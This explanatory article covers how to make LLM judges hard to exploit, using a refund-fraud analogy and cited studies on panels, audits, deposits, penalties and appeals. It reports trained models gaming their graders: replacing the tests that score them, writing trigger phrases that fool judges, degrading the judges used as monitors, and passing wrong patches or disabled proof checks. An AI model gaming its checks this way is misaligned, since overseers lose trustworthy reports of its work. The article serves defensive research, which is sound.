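A stricter rule is to pay only if all the judges approve. Suppose two judges each approve 1% of false claims and refuse 5% of honest ones. If a judge errs with probability p, both err with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), which gives:

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both approve | Honest claims that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 9.8% |
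| 0.44 | 0.45% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% |

The second judge cuts false approvals by a factor of 100 if the two judges' errors are independent, but only by about half if the errors have a correlation of 0.44. At that correlation, if the retailer gets 10,000 false claims and 100,000 honest ones a year, adding the second judge prevents about 55 wrong payments but turns away about 2,700 more honest customers.

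Unanimity is much more useful against a trigger that some judges resist, because a unanimous vote can't accept it more often than the strictest judge does. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on questions from many subjects, "Thought Process:" fooled Qwen2.5-72B 67% of the time, LLaMA3-70B 73% and Claude 4 0.5%. A unanimous vote of these three would accept it at most 0.5% of the time, whereas a majority vote would accept it at least 40% of the time, because the 67% and 73% must overlap by at least that much.

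The retailer should also keep each judge's verdict private. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a trick that fools a given judge, and the tricks for three judges are unrelated. A cheat who sees only the joint decision needs about a million drafts to get past all three, which costs $50,000. If the retailer reports each verdict and the three tricks fit into one claim, the cheat can look for them one at a time, which takes about 300 drafts and costs $15.

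Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it seems, even when no one is searching for their errors. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous in the sentence task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Requiring more judges to agree also leaves many cases undecided. When Hossain and colleagues required three-quarters of ten small judges to agree, only 48.5% of pairs met that threshold.

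Their data also show that a panel can be unreliable even when the correlation between its judges' votes is low. They kept the votes fixed and reversed the correct labels on 20% of the pairs, choosing pairs where judges prone to position bias had voted for the answer that the reversal made wrong. Among the pairs that passed the three-quarters rule, the majority was right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% when they reversed the same number of labels by a simple rule such as length. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent. An attacker who fools just enough judges to win the vote could have a similar effect.

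A panel can therefore block tricks that work on only some of its members and make unrelated errors rarer. It also gives anyone searching for errors a reason to look for those the members share. Gupta and Joshi mention a method of combining verdicts that accounts for shared errors and blocked two known triggers, but they found no study that had trained a policy against such a panel. Liu and colleagues trained a policy against only one judge, and it learned a trick that fooled that judge, the gold judge and usually GPT-4.1.

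## Can outside checks and penalties make an error not worth finding?

A retailer that has bought a better judge, or several, still won't know about every error its judges make. Cheats will look for those errors only if the search pays, so the retailer can also try to make it unprofitable. Random checks, fines and deposits can do this without making the judge more accurate.

### How many claims must the retailer check?

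Suppose staff investigate a random share p of the claims that the judge approves. If they catch a false claim, the cheat loses the refund v and pays a penalty F. An approved false claim then earns the cheat on average

(1 − p)v − pF,

which is zero or less when

p ≥ v / (v + F).

For a $200 refund and an $1,800 penalty, the threshold is 10%. The judge's false positive rate doesn't affect this threshold. It determines how many approvals a cheat gets, but more approvals don't help if each one loses money on average. The same 10% therefore works against both a random 1% error and a torn-box photo that succeeds every time.

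*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same payoff and gives two real examples of penalties. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, which would deter them at a detection rate of 10% to 20%. Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay it plus a fee of up to $100. A $100 fee is enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll if the state catches about 5% of evaders, but the same fee on a $200 refund would require a 67% chance of detection.

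The gain from cheating is smaller if the person also has an honest way to succeed. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, with a further loss of 2 if the fake is caught. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. A refund cheat has no honest way to get the $200, so the full formula applies.

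Investigators also miss some cheating. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on checking that a provider ran the right model, separates the chance of an audit from the chance that the audit detects cheating. If the retailer's staff recognize only half of the false claims they investigate, they have to check 20% of approvals instead of 10%.

With 100,000 honest claims a year, a 10% rate means about 10,000 checks, which cost $100,000 at $10 each. That is five times the $20,000 that the judge's errors cost at first, but much less than the $1.2 million they cost once the torn-box trick had spread. The retailer could save money by checking only suspicious claims. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best way to use a fixed audit budget is to spread it evenly at random over the suspicious reports. But a fixed budget can stop working when a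 trick becomes popular, because 1,000 checks cover 20% of 5,000 suspicious claims but only 2% of 50,000.

### What the formula assumes

The audit must not share the judge's weakness, so staff should check something the cheat can't supply, such as the carrier's damage report.

The retailer also has to identify the claimant and collect the fine. If it can't, F is zero and the formula gives 100%, so it would have to check every claim. The retailer may be unable to fine a cheat who uses thousands of fake accounts.

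People respond to the audit rate they expect, not the true one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that secret audits deter less if people underestimate how often they happen, which is a reason to publish the rate.

Finally, audits sometimes wrongly accuse honest people. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simplest model, the best audit rate is the lowest one that makes cheating unprofitable, because beyond that point extra checks can only hurt honest applicants. (Das and colleagues find that higher penalties never do harm, but in their model an audit never punishes an honest person.)

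The retailer can get the same deterrence from many checks with a low fine or from few checks with a high one. Suppose each claim is for a $200 refund and investigators wrongly accuse 1% of the honest customers they check. If they check 10% of 100,000 honest claims, 100 honest customers are each fined $1,800. If they check 1%, the fine has to be $19,800, and ten honest customers pay it. The second policy needs a tenth as many checks, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm will prefer it if the firm doesn't bear the harm to those customers. A planner who counts that harm would check more and fine less. The law may also not allow a $19,800 fine for a $200 refund.

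### Deposits

A deposit works even if the retailer can't find the cheat afterwards, because the customer pays it before the judge reads the claim. Suppose the retailer returns the deposit D if the judge approves the claim and keeps it otherwise. If the judge approves a share a of the cheat's claims, each try earns av on average and forfeits (1 − a)D. The deposit removes the profit when

D ≥ v · a / (1 − a).

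| Approval rate for the cheat's claims | Deposit needed for a $200 refund |
|---|---|
| 1% | $2.02 |
| 50% | $200 |
| 90% | $1,800 |
| 100% | No deposit is enough |

A random run-to-run error is therefore very easy to defend against. A reliable trigger is much harder to defend against, but the cheat has to find it first. If one draft in 100 contains a pattern that always works, the search takes 100 tries on average. If each failure forfeits a $50 deposit, the 99 failures cost $4,950, which raises the cost of the whole search from $5 to about $5,000. The cheat needs 25 payouts to earn that back. If the retailer notices the pattern and blocks it before then, the average search loses money.

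Random checks can reveal the pattern. If staff check 10% of approvals and can recognize the pattern, they have a 93% chance of finding it within 25 approvals. The cheat collects an average of nine refunds first, or $1,800, which is little more than a third of what the search cost. The search therefore loses money on average even if the retailer never collects a fine, as long as the retailer blocks the pattern and not just the account.

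Rarer patterns take longer to find. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit of a cheated request detects the cheating only 1% of the time. About 3,000 random audits then have a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once, however many requests there are. If a trick appeared in one of every 10,000 approved refunds, finding it with the same confidence would take about 30,000 audits, even if staff always recognized it. But at 100,000 claims a year, the trick would cost the retailer only about $2,000 annually.

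Deposits do nothing against a cheat who finds the trick on a copy of the judge or hears about it from a friend. They also cost honest people money. If the deposit is $50 and the judge refuses 5% of 100,000 honest claims, those customers lose $250,000, and others won't claim at all because they can't spare the $50.

A single deposit that covers many transactions can also become a weaker deterrent after each penalty. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies companies that run language models for customers and could save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Each company puts down one deposit and loses a share of what remains each time it is caught cheating. With a $1,000 deposit and a 20% share, the first penalty is $200 but the eleventh is only about $21, while each act of cheating still saves the company as much as before.

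A stake just large enough to deter cheating on one query is too small to deter it over a long series. Shang and colleagues calculate that three existing systems deter cheating on a single query but leave a long-run gain from cheating of about 1.5% to 8%. Taking the whole stake at the first offense removes that gain but makes a false accusation much more expensive.

### Alternating with a correct judge

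Egashira and colleagues tried a version of random audits in training by replacing their flawed checker with a correct one at regular intervals. For flaws that had caused a plateau, using the correct checker at one step in ten was usually enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For a flaw that had caused a collapse, occasional correct steps slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the correct checker at every second step.

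In most cases, the trigger survived. The models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the flawed checker accepted everything. The steps that used the flawed checker were then wasted because the models learned nothing from them, but the steps that used the correct checker kept improving the arithmetic, which saved the training run. The models also ended up writing the trigger habitually, so the flawed checker would be useless for monitoring them later.

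### Penalizing cheating during training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the tests that graded it. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that passed the tests earned another 3. A monitor subtracted 3 points from answers it flagged as cheating.

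Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time. Successful cheating then scores 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, they score more, averaging 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points, minus 0.1 × 3 for false alarms, which leaves 1.25. If honest attempts succeed at a rate of s, the two options score the same when the monitor's accuracy is 1 − s/2, which is 82.5% here and would be 70% for a policy that solved 60% of the problems.

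This calculation assumes that the monitor's accuracy stays the same during training. Wong and colleagues could guarantee this for artificial monitors, which made errors at random. They compared these with real monitors, which were either an LLM judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Policies still learned to cheat in most runs with the standard real monitors.

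In three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the LLM judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. So a policy can also find errors in a judge that is used only as a monitor.

Several changes helped:

- **A more capable judge.** Policies solved 19.4% of new problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor and 12.7% with Qwen3-235B, although the two had been about equally accurate beforehand.
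- **Flagging more answers.** Catching more of the cheating was worth the extra false alarms, while light or infrequent penalties didn't stop it. But very heavy penalties were risky. When the penalty rose with the monitor's suspicion and had double the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with the policy writing useless answers.
- **Easier problems.** Without a monitor, policies cheated in all runs on the hardest set of problems and in 60% on the easiest. This fits the calculation above, since honest work pays better when it succeeds more often.
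- **Discarding flagged answers.** This worked better than penalties for probes, but it didn't help with LLM judges.

Discarding answers labeled as cheating failed to stop the cheating in four runs out of ten, even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels. The labels covered only successful cheating, so programs that replaced the tests but happened to be correct stayed in the training data and reinforced the habit.

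Wong and colleagues then combined the most useful changes on two other tasks. In medical advice, where the policy could raise its score by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, such answers fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of training without that loophole, and accuracy barely changed. In writing biographies, where the policy could raise its score by inventing facts, the improved LLM judge cut the rate of invention by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. All these results come from one small model, though the ten runs per setting make them more reliable than most of the training evidence on judges' errors.

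### Can tests replace judgment?

Running tests avoids many of an LLM judge's weaknesses, since boasts and polite closing remarks don't affect the results, but wrong work can still pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. An attack succeeded if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the known correct fix.

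Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the success rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on how success is defined, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. Sonnet 5.5's rate is 21.8% if the only differences that count are those on inputs the bug report describes. Both models saw part of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's overall rate was 32.0%.

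Wrong patches were much rarer when nobody had asked for them. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and then served as training examples for another model. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong, and the share was 2.3% in a newer collection.

New tests, the obvious remedy, can also be wrong. Of the LLM-written tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the correct fix. In a version of the experiment that didn't screen out such tests, an LLM judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight flawed tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, he found they had repaired only one.

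Running each new test on both the correct and the wrong patch avoids this problem. Rajan later used this method to produce a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches. The method still fixes only the errors someone has found. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing tasks, yet Sonnet 5.5 found a way past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a test is sound. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, an AI agent with an hour per task couldn't fool any of 61 graders. When Rajan then corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks, five graders accepted clearly wrong results.

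*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends that a mechanical check should be able to overrule an LLM's approval, but never the other way round. One of its examples shows that the mechanical parts need testing too. An automatic optimizer replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The software filled in each missing rating with 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the human average. The measured error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the broken prompt.

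The paper also suggests planting cases that a system can pass only by cheating. For example, the answer key for a maths test could include a deliberately wrong answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer has probably read the key.

### What a formal proof leaves open

A test covers only the inputs that someone chose, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules, so it rejects invalid arguments, even persuasive ones.

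The software around the checker can still fail. Rajan found a task in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, that accepted a Lean proof even though the submission had switched off an essential check. Rechecking the proof with an unmodified copy of Lean should prevent this.

A more basic problem is that the proved statement may not be the intended one. Suppose the theorem is that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The theorem also has to state that the output contains the same items as the input. Until someone notices the omission, the checker will accept a valid proof about a useless program every time.

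The retailer could prove that its software never refunds the same order twice. Someone would still have to judge the evidence that a box was torn in transit, because a proof about the software can't show what happened to the box.

### Who will appeal?

A right of appeal would reduce the harm to honest customers whose claims the judge refuses. Suppose a customer can pay $20 to have a person review the claim, and a successful appeal returns the fee and the $50 deposit along with the $200 refund. If honest customers win 95% of their appeals and cheats win 1%, an honest customer gains more than $230 per appeal on average, while a cheat loses about $17. A modest fee can discourage cheats from appealing, as long as the reviewer is much better than the judge at telling them from honest customers.

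These appeals don't correct false positives, because a cheat won't complain about an approved claim. In a prediction market, traders on the losing side have a reason to object, but the retailer would have to pay someone to look for wrongly approved claims. *TAO* (2025) describes a system for checking neural-network computations in which both the submitter of a result and any challenger put down a deposit. It sets the amounts so that challengers profit from contesting fraudulent results but not from making groundless challenges.

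If a check costs a challenger $10 and 1% of approved claims are false, finding a false one costs $1,000 on average. An $1,800 fine would cover that. But if only 0.1% are false, finding one costs $10,000, so challengers stop looking and cheating may return. *TAO* also uses users' fees to fund random audits, which can continue even when challenges don't pay.

An appeal helps little if the reviewer has the same weakness as the original judge. Hossain and colleagues propose an evidence market in which people bid for the right to dispute a piece of evidence, and the winner submits a written counter-argument. An LLM judge still decides what to accept, and they acknowledge that it remains a single point of failure.

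### Stopping before the damage grows

A stopping rule can limit the loss from a trick that nobody has identified. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a training run after several consecutive declines on an outside evaluation and keeping the best earlier version of the model. In simulations, this rule stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and those slightly too early. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested a similar idea on a real model, Llama2-7B, by stopping training when a detector found signs of reward hacking. This gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

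Both methods need an outside signal that the policy hasn't also learned to exploit. Early stopping would have worked well in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, but not in Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, because the outside judge's score kept rising.

The retailer could apply a similar rule to refunds, sending all claims to staff for the rest of the week once automatic approvals exceed the normal weekly number by 10%. At about 95,000 approvals a year, this would limit the extra loss to roughly $37,000 a week, however the cheats got their claims approved. But cheats who stayed just below the limit could still take $1.9 million a year, so staff should investigate any lasting rise in approvals, even if it never triggers the rule.
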